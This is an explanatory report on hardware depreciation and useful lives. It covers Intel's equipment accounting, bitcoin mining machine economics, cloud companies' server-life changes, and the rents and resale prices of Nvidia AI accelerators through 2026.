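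The table shows a hypothetical $1 billion set of equipment that runs for ten years. Its customers pay 30% less from the sixth year, and running costs stay at $200 million a year. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Years 1 to 5 | Years 6 to 8 | Years 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 500 | 350 | 350 |
| Sales minus running costs | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Profit with a five-year life | 100 | 150 | 150 |
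| Profit with an eight-year life | 175 | 25 | 150 |

When the equipment is depreciated over five years, reported profit rises in the sixth year, although the equipment now brings in half as much cash. An old production line can therefore report high profits even if its machines have lost value, because the owner has already charged their cost and they still earn more than they cost to run.

In January 2023, Intel extended the useful life of certain production machinery from five years to eight. It expected this to cut depreciation by about $4.2 billion that year, adding about $2.6 billion to gross margin and reducing research costs by $400 million. The other $1.2 billion would not affect 2023 profit, because a chipmaker includes factory depreciation in the cost of its chips and records it as an expense only when it sells them. Intel reported an operating profit of $93 million for 2023. Without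 the expected benefit of about $3 billion, it would have made an operating loss of roughly $2.9 billion.

The benefit was unusually large at first because the change also applied to machines that Intel already owned. Yearly depreciation on a two-year-old machine that had cost $100 million fell from $20 million to $10 million. A new $100 million machine depreciates by $12.5 million a year over eight years, so the saving shrinks as Intel replaces its older equipment.

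A longer life also leaves more book value to write off if a forecast proves wrong. By the end of September 2024, a machine bought for $100 million at the start of 2021 would have had a book value of $42.5 million, compared with $25 million on the five-year schedule. In that quarter Intel recorded $3.1 billion of impairments and accelerated depreciation on manufacturing equipment, mostly for a process called Intel 7, which entered large-scale production in 2021. In the second quarter of 2025 it charged about $800 million more for surplus machines that it had no plans to reuse.

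These charges fell mainly on particular machines that Intel no longer expected to need, so they do not prove that eight years was too long for its equipment in general. Demand later proved higher than expected. In October 2025, a year after the large write-down, Intel said that a shortage of capacity on Intel 7 and its predecessor had kept it from filling all its orders. US accounting rules did not allow it to reverse the earlier impairments on equipment it was still using.

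## Bitcoin mining machines, 2013 to 2023

A bitcoin mining chip performs only one calculation, which only the bitcoin network pays for, whereas an old chip factory can keep earning because many products still need its process. Mining chips lose value faster than most computers, even while they still work, because each one earns a share of a fixed reward and that share shrinks whenever someone switches on a new machine.

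Bitcoin is a digital currency, and miners are the companies and individuals who keep its ledger of payments. Their machines make guesses, called hashes, at the answer to a numerical puzzle. About every ten minutes one miner finds an answer, adds a block of payments to the ledger and receives newly issued bitcoins plus small fees. When more computing power joins, the network makes the puzzle harder, so miners still add only about 144 blocks a day. From May 2020 until April 2024 miners received 6.25 new bitcoins per block, or about 900 a day for all miners together. The number of new bitcoins per block halves roughly every four years.

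### What a machine earns

Yaish and Zohar (2023), in *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing*, model a miner's income in a way that comes down to this:

daily surplus = (machine's computing power ÷ network's computing power) × coins issued a day × price of a coin − cost of electricity

*Hashrate Index 2022 Year In Review* (Harper, Mellerud and colleagues, 2023) uses figures of 100 trillion hashes a second and 3.25 kilowatts for the Antminer S19 Pro, a popular model from the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain. If the whole network makes two million times as many hashes a second, the machine earns 0.00045 bitcoins a day. The table assumes that electricity costs $0.06 per kilowatt-hour and leaves out fees.

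| | Income a day | Electricity a day | Surplus a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin at $40,000 | $18.00 | $4.68 | $13.32 |
| Network power doubles | $9.00 | $4.68 | $4.32 |
| Network power doubles and bitcoin falls to $20,000 | $4.50 | $4.68 | −$0.18 |

The machine does the same work in every row. When the network doubles, the machine's income halves but its surplus falls by 68%, because the electricity bill stays the same. In the last row, the owner should switch the machine off. A second doubling of the network would have the same effect as the fall in bitcoin's price.

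The owner can switch the machine on again if the price recovers, and that possibility is worth money. Yaish and Zohar therefore treat a mining machine as a bundle of options to turn electricity into bitcoins. In their example, a machine can mine exactly one bitcoin tomorrow, using $250 of electricity. A bitcoin costs $400 today and will cost either $800 or $200 tomorrow. The owner runs the machine and makes $550 if the price is $800, but leaves it off and loses nothing if the price is $200.

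Someone without a machine can get the same result by borrowing $183.33 and adding $183.33 of their own money to buy eleven-twelfths of a bitcoin for $366.67. A day's use of the machine should therefore also cost $183.33. The usual method, which subtracts the cost of electricity from today's bitcoin price, gives only $150. So a machine that cannot cover its electricity cost today can still be worth something.

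A mining machine's early use is worth much more than its later use. Yaish and Zohar estimate that waiting an extra month for delivery cut a machine's value by about 30%. They also found that buyers had historically paid too much, since a portfolio of bitcoins and bonds that imitated the machine's income cost less and earned more.

### Machine generations

Miners began with ordinary computer processors. By October 2010 they were using graphics chips (GPUs), which were about six times as efficient, according to *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023). In 2013 manufacturers began delivering application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed only for mining.

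Every machine earns the same amount for a given number of hashes, so more efficient machines earn more per unit of electricity. The table combines Harper and colleagues' income figures with the energy use those figures imply. The 2013 machine is a small USB device, and MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware* gives its speed and power.

| Machine | Year | Joules per trillion hashes | Income per megawatt-hour, end of 2022 |
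|---|---|---|---|
| Block Erupter USB | 2013 | about 7,440 | less than $1 |
| Antminer S9 | 2016 | about 98 | $28 |
| Antminer S17 | 2019 | about 45 | $61 |
| Antminer S19 Pro | 2020 | about 30 | $92 |
| Antminer S19 XP | 2022 | about 21.5 | $127 |

American industrial customers paid an average of $93 per megawatt-hour at the end of 2022. At that price, only the newest machine in the table made a surplus, though most miners paid less for power.

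Energy use per hash fell by about 76% a year between the first two machines, 26% a year from the S9 to the S19 Pro, and 15% a year from the S19 Pro to the S19 XP. Neumueller expects this slowdown to keep older machines profitable for longer. Machines have continued to improve, and MiningBoard puts the best current ones at about 9 joules per terahash.

### Butler's depreciation curves

Listed miners generally depreciated their machines over five years by the straight-line method, which suits a machine that mines the same number of bitcoins every year. In *The problem with bitcoin miners*, Butler (2022) tested this method against the network's history. He took a machine that started in early 2017 and ran at a constant speed for five years, and calculated how many of its bitcoins it still had to mine at each date. He then repeated the calculation for machines starting in every quarter since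 bitcoin began.

The curves begin and end at the same points as the straight line but run below it in between, because a machine mines most of its bitcoins early. Butler compares the machine to an oil well, which produces less as it ages.

The table shows a hypothetical machine that mines half as many bitcoins each year as the year before, with a constant coin price. In the last column, electricity costs 20% of the first year's income every year, so the owner switches the machine off after three years, when its income would no longer cover the electricity.

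| Age in years | Straight-line book value | Share of bitcoins still to mine | Share of surplus still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 48% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% | 4% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column reflects an objection from David Rosenthal, an early Nvidia employee. In *Generally Accepted Accounting Principles* (DSHR's Blog, 2022), he argues that Butler's curves are too generous because a machine's useful life ends once the bitcoins it mines no longer pay for its electricity. He prefers Alex de Vries and Christian Stoll's estimate that machines become unprofitable after less than 1.29 years on average, which Digiconomist's *Bitcoin's growing e-waste problem* also reports.

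Rosenthal is right that the cost of electricity determines when to switch a machine off, but when he concludes that its value then drops to zero, he overlooks the chance that it will be switched on again. The best counterexample is the S9, which in late 2021, five years after its launch, earned $175 per megawatt-hour and was very profitable at ordinary American power prices. No BS Bitcoin's *Tracing ASIC Fingerprints to Reshape Our Understanding of Bitcoin Mining* describes a study that identified machines from patterns in the numbers they tried. The study found that the S9 stayed in use for years, while use of the newer S17 declined quickly because many units had a design fault. Neumueller reports that the industry usually expects machines to last three to five years.

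Butler also measures a machine's output in bitcoins, although miners pay their bills in dollars. A bitcoin cost about $1,000 when his 2017 machine started and about $46,000 when its five years ended, so the machine's income in dollars fell far less than its output in bitcoins. He replies that a rising price attracts more competing machines, and that anyone who expects the price to rise should buy bitcoins instead. He was betting that shares of companies he discussed would fall, so he stood to gain if readers agreed with him. Still, his curves show that a constant hash rate does not justify charging the same depreciation every year.

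Butler found that the number of bitcoins mined per dollar of book assets had generally fallen over about a year at two listed miners, Riot and Marathon. He admits that the period is too short to prove much. The ratio would also fall if a company bought machines faster than it could plug them in.

### The 2022 downturn

In 2022 the price of bitcoin fell by 65% and the network's computing power rose by 41%, which would cut income per hash to about 25% of its starting level (0.35 ÷ 1.41). Harper and colleagues' figures match this estimate. A machine that made 100 trillion hashes a second earned $24.69 a day at the start of the year and about $6.00 at the end. With electricity at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, the S19 Pro's daily income after electricity fell by 90%, from $20.79 to $2.10.

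Much of the new computing power came from publicly listed mining companies, which had ordered machines in 2021 with money raised during the boom. The machines arrived after bitcoin's price had fallen, but the companies switched them on because the revenue still covered the cost of electricity. Many miners had also not locked in their electricity prices before they rose.

Machine prices fell with the surplus. A machine of the S19's generation that made 100 trillion hashes a second cost about $10,100 in January and $1,490 at the year's low, a fall of 85%. Prices fell by 87% for the S17's generation and 82% for the S9's. The machines lost value mainly because the same number of hashes earned less. The S19 XP's better efficiency cannot explain most of the loss, since prices for all three generations fell by similar percentages.

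Returns on mining machines depended heavily on when they were bought. In Harper and colleagues' model, machines bought in the first quarter of 2021 paid for themselves, but those bought from September to December 2021 would recover no more than 65% of their cost by February 2024. The 65% figure is partly based on projected income.

Core Scientific, the largest listed miner by computing power, recorded an impairment of $590.7 million on property, plant and equipment in 2022. It blamed the lower bitcoin price, higher electricity costs and the growth of the network. According to a later results statement on Business Wire, $531.4 million of the charge fell in the fourth quarter. At the end of September the company had still valued these assets at $1.16 billion, nearly twice the figure at the end of 2021, because it had kept adding more. Prices for the newest generation of machines had fallen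 in every week of the year, but the accounts showed most of the loss only in the last quarter.

Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2022 and reported a loss of $2.15 billion for the year. Equipment accounted for little more than a quarter of that loss, and a write-down of goodwill and other intangible assets accounted for $1.06 billion.

Waiting for a recovery helped miners less than it had helped owners of memory chips after 1985. The network's average computing power rose by 65% between March 2022 and March 2023, according to Neumueller's figures, so Bitcoin's price would have had to rise by 65% to keep an existing machine's income from falling. Some listed miners have since shortened their depreciation schedules to as little as three years, according to *Decentralized Consensus from Quantum Proof of Position* (2026).

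### Lenders with machines as collateral

Harper and colleagues estimated that miners owed between $2 billion and $4 billion on loans for machines. They modelled a typical loan that covered 75% of the price, charged 15% interest and ran for 18 months.

On a $10,000 machine bought in January 2022, the loan would be $7,500 and the first monthly payment about $510. The machine's surplus was then about $620 a month, enough to cover the payment, but by December it had fallen to $63. Even if the borrower had made twelve payments, it would still owe $2,500 on a machine worth about $1,490. Sellers who had to unload many machines at once usually accepted 10% to 25% less, so the lender would recover about half of what it was owed.

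Many loans let the lender claim only the machines, so a borrower could do better by handing over the hardware than by paying, even if it had the cash. The same was true of the disk-drive loans of the 1980s. *Foolish Lenders* (DSHR's Blog, 2022) quotes Bloomberg reports of several cases. Stronghold, a listed miner, returned about 26,200 machines to the lender NYDIG to cancel $67 million of debt, or about $2,560 a machine. Iris Energy expected to default on $108 million of loans. The bankrupt lender BlockFi later tried to sell $160 million of loans backed by about 68,000 machines.

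The lenders had to sell into a glut. Industry executives' estimates of unopened new machines ranged from about 250,000 to 500,000. NYDIG, Galaxy and Foundry ran seized machines themselves. This brought in some income but kept the network's computing power high, which reduced the earnings of borrowers who were still repaying their loans.

### Nvidia's inventory charges

Unlike bitcoin mining machines, graphics chips (GPUs) had other uses. Miners no longer used them for bitcoin but did use them for Ethereum, a rival currency that paid miners $8.87 billion in 2022 before it stopped using mining that September. Some miners then sold their GPUs, while the mining companies Hut 8 and Hive moved as many as they could to other computing work. The average eBay price of Nvidia's RTX 3090 GPU fell by only 9% between August and November, but buyers had long expected Ethereum to end mining, so part of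 the fall had probably come before August.

Nvidia also had too many chips. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes a supply chain that "swung from severe shortage to excess". The company set aside $2.17 billion for excess inventory and purchase commitments in the financial year that ended in January 2023.

Mining accounts for only part of this charge, and nobody outside the company can say how much. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 27% that year to $9.07 billion, according to its results as reposted by TechPowerUp. Gamers were buying less after the pandemic, and so were miners, who bought many gaming cards through the same shops. Nvidia said in 2022 that it could not accurately measure how much weaker mining had reduced gaming sales.

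Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 41% to $15.01 billion, but data-centre chips also contributed to its inventory charges. In the quarter to October 2022, Nvidia attributed most of a $702 million charge to weaker data-centre demand in China. That charge was about a third of the year's $2.17 billion total, so the whole total should not be attributed to a mining crash. Like Cisco's charge in 2001, the total is also weak evidence of how fast customers' chips lost value.

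### How AI accelerators compare

In *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), Rosenthal applied the lesson of mining machines to AI chips. Each generation of accelerators does more work for the same electricity, and Nvidia now releases new ones every year. He imagines a lender that seizes one-year-old accelerators shortly before the next generation arrives. Five-year straight-line depreciation would value them at 80% of their cost, but he guesses that a buyer would pay 20% of it.

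Electricity takes a much smaller share of an AI accelerator's income than of a mining machine's. At the end of 2022, electricity took 65% of the S19 Pro's income, even at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. Rosenthal quotes a rent of $2.80 an hour for Nvidia's B200 accelerator in September 2025. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling draw two kilowatts, electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour costs $0.16 an hour, or about 6% of the rent. Space, staff and networks add to the owner's costs, but the rent could fall a long way before electricity alone forced the owner to switch the chip off.

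An accelerator can also run many different programs, so its owner can move it to less demanding work as it ages, which the owner of a mining ASIC can't do.

The largest difference between bitcoin mining and AI computing is that miners share a fixed reward. When the bitcoin network doubles its computing power, each hash earns half as many bitcoins, regardless of demand. If AI companies double their computing power, income per unit halves only if customers' total spending stays the same, and it holds steady if spending doubles too. There could still be a glut of AI chips like the one in 2022 if companies order them during a shortage and demand then grows more slowly than they expected.

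## Cloud companies change the lives of their servers, 2020 to 2026

Cloud companies rent out computing power from machines they own, so they bear the loss when those machines lose value, as IBM did with its rented mainframes. Until the end of 2019, Amazon depreciated its servers over three years. By 2024 it depreciated them over six, and its main rivals had made similar changes.

Amazon moved first in January 2020, raising the useful life of its servers from three years to four. It credited "continuous improvements in our hardware, software, and data center designs" in *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures*, a note to its 2020 accounts. The change cut that year's depreciation by $2.7 billion and raised after-tax profit by $2.0 billion.

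In January 2022 Amazon lengthened the useful life of its servers from four years to five and of its networking equipment from five to six, and gave the same reason. In the matching note for 2021, Amazon expected this to add $3.1 billion to operating income (profit before interest and tax), counting only equipment it already owned. The change reduced depreciation by $3.6 billion once equipment bought during 2022 was included, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, a collection of extracts from the company's filings.

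In July 2022, Microsoft lengthened the useful life of its servers and network equipment from four years to six in a single step. It cited advances in technology and software that helped it run the equipment more efficiently, as quoted in Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Alphabet, Google's parent, did the same in 2023, according to a timeline in theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*. Elder (2026), in *Big tech’s $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, reports that this added $3 billion to Alphabet's earnings guidance. Oracle has also lengthened its servers' lives, Cooper notes.

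| Effective | Company | Equipment | Useful life | Reported effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Amazon | Servers | 3 to 4 years | Net income up $2.0 billion in 2020 |
| January 2022 | Amazon | Servers | 4 to 5 years | Net loss $2.8 billion smaller in 2022, including network equipment |
| January 2022 | Amazon | Network equipment | 5 to 6 years | Included above |
| July 2022 | Microsoft | Servers and network equipment | 4 to 6 years | Higher gross margin |
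| 2023 | Alphabet | Servers | 4 to 6 years | Earnings guidance up $3 billion |
| January 2024 | Amazon | Servers | 5 to 6 years | Net income up $2.5 billion in 2024 |
| January 2025 | Amazon | Some servers and network equipment | 6 to 5 years | Net income down $1.0 billion in 2025 |
| January 2025 | Meta | Most servers and network equipment | 5 to 5.5 years | Net income up $2.59 billion in 2025 |

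As with Intel's factory machinery, the gain from an extension shrinks with time, and for the oldest machines it soon reverses. If a company extends the life of its $60,000 servers from five years to six, depreciation on a new server falls from $12,000 a year to $10,000. A four-year-old server has $12,000 left on the books, which the company now charges over two years instead of one. For the old server, the extension therefore raises profit by $6,000 in the first year, three times as much as for the new one, but lowers it by $6,000 in the second.

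Amazon's savings from the 2024 extension followed this pattern, falling from $897 million in the first quarter to $786 million in the second and $760 million in the third. Microsoft's cloud gross margin fell slightly in its 2024 financial year, but the company said it would have risen slightly without the accounting change, so the change must have helped less in its second year than in its first. Microsoft also said that its overall gross margin rose two percentage points that year, excluding the effect of the accounting change. Hudson Labs misreads this as the amount that the longer lives added to the margin.

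The extensions explain only part of the rise in cloud profits. The operating margin of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rose from 24.0% in the first quarter of 2023 to 37.6% in the first quarter of 2024. The $897 million saving from the longer life equals 3.6% of AWS's sales in the first quarter of 2024, so it accounts for at most about a fourth of the 13.6-point increase.

### The engineering case for longer lives

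If each new processor improves less on the one before, an owner has less reason to replace the old one. theCUBE Research argues that Amazon could keep its servers past three years partly because of a slowdown in Moore's law, the long-standing trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. It offers no measurements, but the argument fits Byrne and colleagues' finding that the price of desktop computing power fell much more slowly after 2002, and Whelan's model, in which a slower price decline lengthens a computer's life.

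That supports the direction of Amazon's change but not the exact number of years, since the price data cover desktops and end in 2014. The argument is weaker for AI accelerators, because theCUBE Research expects a new design every 12 to 18 months.

Better software and maintenance can lengthen a machine's life by lowering its running cost or getting more work out of it. Microsoft made a similar argument in 2022. Rajgopal reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the argument again in November 2026, saying that software could keep even old hardware productive for longer.

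Some evidence suggests that software has brought large gains. On an earnings call in July, Microsoft (2026) said that since the start of the year it had quadrupled the amount of work its systems could do for Copilot, its AI assistant. It credited improvements to chips and whole systems as well as software, so software's share of the gain is unknown.

Better software often speeds up new machines too. If an old server and a new one both do four times as much work, the new one is still faster by the same ratio, and competition may force companies to pass the gain on to customers as lower prices. Software helps old machines most when it cuts a fixed cost such as maintenance, or when customers want more computing power than the company can supply. Microsoft said in July 2026 that demand still exceeded its capacity. But old machines that are busy during a shortage might not stay busy once supply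 exceeds demand.

Old machines can also move to less demanding work. theCUBE Research expects an accelerator to spend its first two years on training (building a new AI model from data). It would spend years three and four on inference (running finished models) for users who want an immediate answer, and years five and six on jobs that can wait. The firm says Amazon kept earning money from its ordinary servers in a similar way, because its customers' needs vary widely.

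This is a forecast, and it gives no figures for how heavily accelerators of each age are used or how much revenue they bring in. One of the chips in the example, Nvidia's GB200, was too new to have reached the later stages. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), another version of the same article, discloses that many of the companies it covers sponsor theCUBE, but says they have no editorial control. Even so, the article predicts that cloud companies will eventually shorten the useful lives they assign to their hardware from six years to five.

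Even if lighter work lets a machine last for many years, its earnings fall over that time, which would justify higher depreciation in the early years. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all use the straight-line method instead, which charges the same amount each year.

The best evidence would be the companies' own records of when they retire servers and what older ones earn. Amazon completed studies of useful lives in late 2021 and late 2024 but told investors only what it had decided. Elder complains that Alphabet and its peers reveal very little about depreciation. Rajgopal cautions that the accounting isn't necessarily right just because old chips still work.

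### Amazon and Meta move in opposite directions

After a study in late 2024, Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years back to five, starting in January 2025. The six-year life had been in effect for only a year. Amazon also decided, mostly in the last quarter of 2024, to retire some equipment early. It attributed both decisions to faster technical progress, particularly in AI.

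The early retirements led to about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in that quarter. Accelerated depreciation means charging a machine's remaining cost over the shorter time it has left. Suppose a $30,000 server is three years into a six-year life, so $15,000 of its cost is still on the books. If the company decides to retire it in six months, it charges the full $15,000 over those months instead of $2,500. Amazon expected the early retirements to cost another $600 million in 2025.

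Amazon did not say what kind of machines it was retiring. They may have been early AI servers that newer ones had made obsolete, or ordinary servers that still earned more than they cost to run but took up power and space that Amazon could use more profitably for AI. If they were ordinary servers, the charge would be weak evidence about how long AI chips last.

Amazon first estimated that the shorter life would reduce its 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion, again counting only equipment it already owned. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 put the extra depreciation at $1.4 billion, including equipment bought during the year. The quarterly cost rose from $217 million in the first quarter to $392 million in the third and about $510 million in the fourth. Unlike the gain from the 2024 extension, it kept growing, because Amazon was buying more of the equipment that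 now had a five-year life.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much of this equipment Amazon bought. Shortening the equipment's life from six years to five raises the yearly depreciation on new purchases by one-thirtieth of their cost. If purchases during 2025 account for about $0.7 billion of the extra depreciation, and Amazon spread them evenly over the year, those purchases totaled roughly $40 billion.

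On the same date, Amazon lengthened the life of its heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen. It expected this to add about $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025, more than two-thirds of the $1.3 billion it expected to lose from the shorter server life and the early retirements. The gain went to its retail businesses, while AWS bore most of the cost.

In January 2025, Meta instead raised the useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years, after its own assessment. According to Meta's figures, quoted by Hudson Labs, the change cut 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share.

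The two companies moved in opposite directions but ended up with similar estimates. A $30,000 server costs Meta $5,455 a year in depreciation. The same server costs Amazon $6,000 a year if it belongs to the subset with the shorter life and $5,000 otherwise.

A small difference could also reflect how each company uses its machines. Rajgopal points out that Meta does not rent computing power to outsiders. Meta can therefore decide for itself when an old server is still good enough, whereas AWS's customers can rent a newer one elsewhere.

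Critics accuse the largest cloud companies of choosing long useful lives for their servers to raise profits. Amazon's cut is harder to explain that way than Meta's extension, because the cut lowered Amazon's profit. But Amazon shortened the lives of only some equipment, and one company's decision does not establish the right life for everyone's accelerators.

### Useful lives in 2026

In a September 2026 overview, Cooper still treats Amazon's cut as the exception to a run of extensions. Hudson Labs' record of Amazon's changes, which includes results up to March 2026, lists none after January 2025. Microsoft kept its range of two to six years in its annual report for the year to June 2026. Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 give six years as the general life for servers and network equipment.

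The table adds CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, three companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Their figures come from theCUBE Research. The entry for Oracle reflects Cooper's description of the whole industry. The last column shows straight-line depreciation with no residual value.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Date | Yearly charge on $1 billion of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | End of 2025 | $200 million or $167 million |
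| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | June 2026 | $167 million to $500 million |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | End of 2025 | $167 million |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | From January 2025 | $182 million |
| Oracle | 5 or 6 years | September 2026 | $167 million or $200 million |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Late 2025 | $167 million |
| Lambda | 5 years | Late 2025 | $200 million |
| Nebius | 4 years | Late 2025 | $250 million |

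Nebius records 50% more depreciation a year than CoreWeave on equipment of the same cost. theCUBE Research calls CoreWeave's six-year depreciation period aggressive because the company concentrates on AI, while the largest cloud companies have more kinds of work for old machines. Whether six years is too long for CoreWeave depends largely on what customers will pay to rent its older chips.

Investors also learn little from a range such as Microsoft's, because Microsoft could cut the useful life of many of its machines from six years to four without changing the range.

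The assumed useful life of servers affects profit more as the companies buy more equipment. Microsoft reported capital spending of $41 billion for the quarter to June 2026, about two-thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly processors and accelerators. Those assets would add about $4.6 billion a year to depreciation if spread over six years, or about $5.5 billion if spread over five. The one-year difference therefore changes yearly profit before tax by about $0.9 billion for a single quarter's purchases.

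The useful-life change Microsoft announced in July 2026 was for buildings. The company raised the life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, citing its operating history and how long it expected to use them. It said the change would barely affect operating income in the year to June 2027 but would reduce reported capital spending.

This is because US rules treat a lease as a finance lease, much like a purchase on credit, if it covers most of the asset's remaining life. Companies often take "most" to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so after the change it can count as an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital spending but not operating leases. In July it adjusted its capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion and said its investment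 plans had not otherwise changed. It will therefore report lower capital spending relative to revenue, even if it occupies the same buildings.

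## Rents, resale prices and lifespans of AI chips, 2020 to 2026

The useful lives that cloud companies assign to their servers are forecasts, which can now be checked against rents, resale prices and failure records for older AI chips. Most of the evidence concerns four Nvidia accelerators: the V100, A100, H100 and B200.

### What each generation added

The table uses Nvidia's specifications for power and for peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. The launch prices of the V100 and A100 and the H100's 2024 price of about $32,000 come from Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a cluster from second-hand V100s. The late-2025 price of the B200 comes from an investor newsletter, Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*.

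| Chip | Released | Price | Peak speed, trillion operations a second | Power, watts | Speed per dollar, against the chip before | Speed per watt, against the chip before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | $10,000 | 125 | 300 | | |
| A100 | 2020 | $12,000 | 312 | 400 | 2.1 times | 1.9 times |
| H100 | 2022 | $32,000 | 989 | 700 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| B200 | late 2024 | $40,000 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |

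From the V100 to the B200, the price of a given peak speed fell by about 18% a year. That is close to the rates for desktops after 2003 (14%) and IBM mainframes (20%), but far below the rate for personal computers in the 1990s.

Peak speed leaves out much of the improvement, though. Newer chips also have more and faster memory, and can calculate with shorter numbers. Temple 8 puts the B200 at about 12,300 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and the H100 at about 3,000, a ratio of about four rather than two. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that in 2026 Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, could produce 30 times as many tokens a second as the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, could a year earlier. That comparison includes a year of software improvements, so it overstates the hardware's contribution.

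### H100 rents from 2023 to 2025

H100s rent at several different prices at any one time. Customers who need one for hours or days pay a spot or on-demand price. Those who commit for longer negotiate a contract price, which is usually lower. Providers also advertise list prices, which customers may not pay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that most rentals run for at least six months at prices that neither side publishes. Providers of on-demand chips change their prices only occasionally, so list prices can stay flat while demand changes a lot.

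The well-known H100 rent of more than $8 an hour is a short-term price from 2023. Cheah recalls in *$2 H100s* that rents started at about $4.70, passed $8 as start-ups rushed to train models, and fell to about $2.85 by early 2024. That August, customers could find small amounts of H100 time at auction for $1 to $2 an hour.

The next table shows two other series from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges cover the middle half of prices for one-year contracts. The composite index combines short-term prices with contract surveys and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies.

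| Period | One-year contracts, $ an hour | Composite index, $ an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70 to 3.40 | |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65 to 3.30 | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20 to 2.50 | 4.77 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80 to 2.10 | 3.60 |
| October 2025 | 1.45 to 1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50 to 2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00 to 2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10 to 2.70 | |

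The midpoint for one-year contracts fell 44%, from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. Much of the almost 80% difference between $8 and $1.70 comes from comparing an hourly rental during a panic with a one-year commitment. Between October 2025 and March 2026, contract rents rose 38% to $2.35, while the composite fell slightly.

Cheah attributes the earlier fall to delayed shipments of H100s arriving while demand weakened. Many start-ups had stopped training their own models and were adapting free ones instead, which takes far fewer chips. Some had already committed to renting chips for three to five years, often paying half or more in advance, so they sublet those they no longer needed at whatever price they could get. Cheah runs a company that rents chips to serve models, so he benefited from low rents, but the later contract data support his account.

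Early buyers still did well. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the cost of an H100 in late 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and its running cost at $0.40 an hour. An owner who rented one out on three consecutive one-year contracts from September 2023, at the midpoint rent each time, would have earned about $22,600 after running costs in the first year, $16,600 in the second and $11,800 in the third. The owner would have recovered the $40,000 in a little over two years.

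### Why rents rose in 2026

Before late 2025, most of the industry expected Hopper rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, because they do the same work for much less money. SemiAnalysis instead found that demand was growing faster than supply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later, largely because of its coding tools. Software agents that work through many steps, and models that generate images and video, also used far more computing than ordinary chat.

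New supply came more slowly than planned. Contract prices for some memory chips rose to four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. As a result, some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to start up before August or September. Existing tenants also held on to their H100s, some renewing at the same rent they had agreed two or three years earlier and some signing for four more years.

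SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has a financial interest in an active market. But other price series also rose. The investor Tunguz cites an index from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, on which the B200's short-term rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. Its lead over the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, widened from $0.28 to $1.80, so the H200's rent must have risen from $2.03 to $3.15, or 55%. Both chips became more expensive to rent, as one would expect in a general shortage, and the newer chip's rent rose more.

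Better software is a less convincing explanation for the rise. Analysts at Alpine Macro estimate in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) that software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. They add that inference often does not need the latest hardware, because more old chips can do the same job. Both points help explain why customers can still use old chips. But software that speeds up every chip also adds to supply, so rents rise only if customers' spending grows even more.

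The shortage also reversed the usual downward revaluation of old hardware. Temple 8 expected a B200 bought for $40,000 in late 2025 to cost more to replace a year later, because memory was getting more expensive. When replacement costs rise, old machines can gain value even as they fall further behind the newest ones.

The lower prices of long contracts suggest that customers and providers did not expect 2026 rents to last. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) reports that contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt of AI computing, while five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. To explain the whole gap, expected falls in rent would have to be between 30% and 55% a year. The expected falls were probably smaller, because a customer who commits to five years can demand a discount, and some of the long contracts may predate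 the rise in rents.

### Rents at the end of 2026

The last range for one-year contracts in SemiAnalysis' published history is $2.10 to $2.70, for April 2026. These contracts then became hard to get. By mid-2026, SemiAnalysis knew of only a few specialised providers that still offered them, and some of those wanted the whole year's rent in advance.

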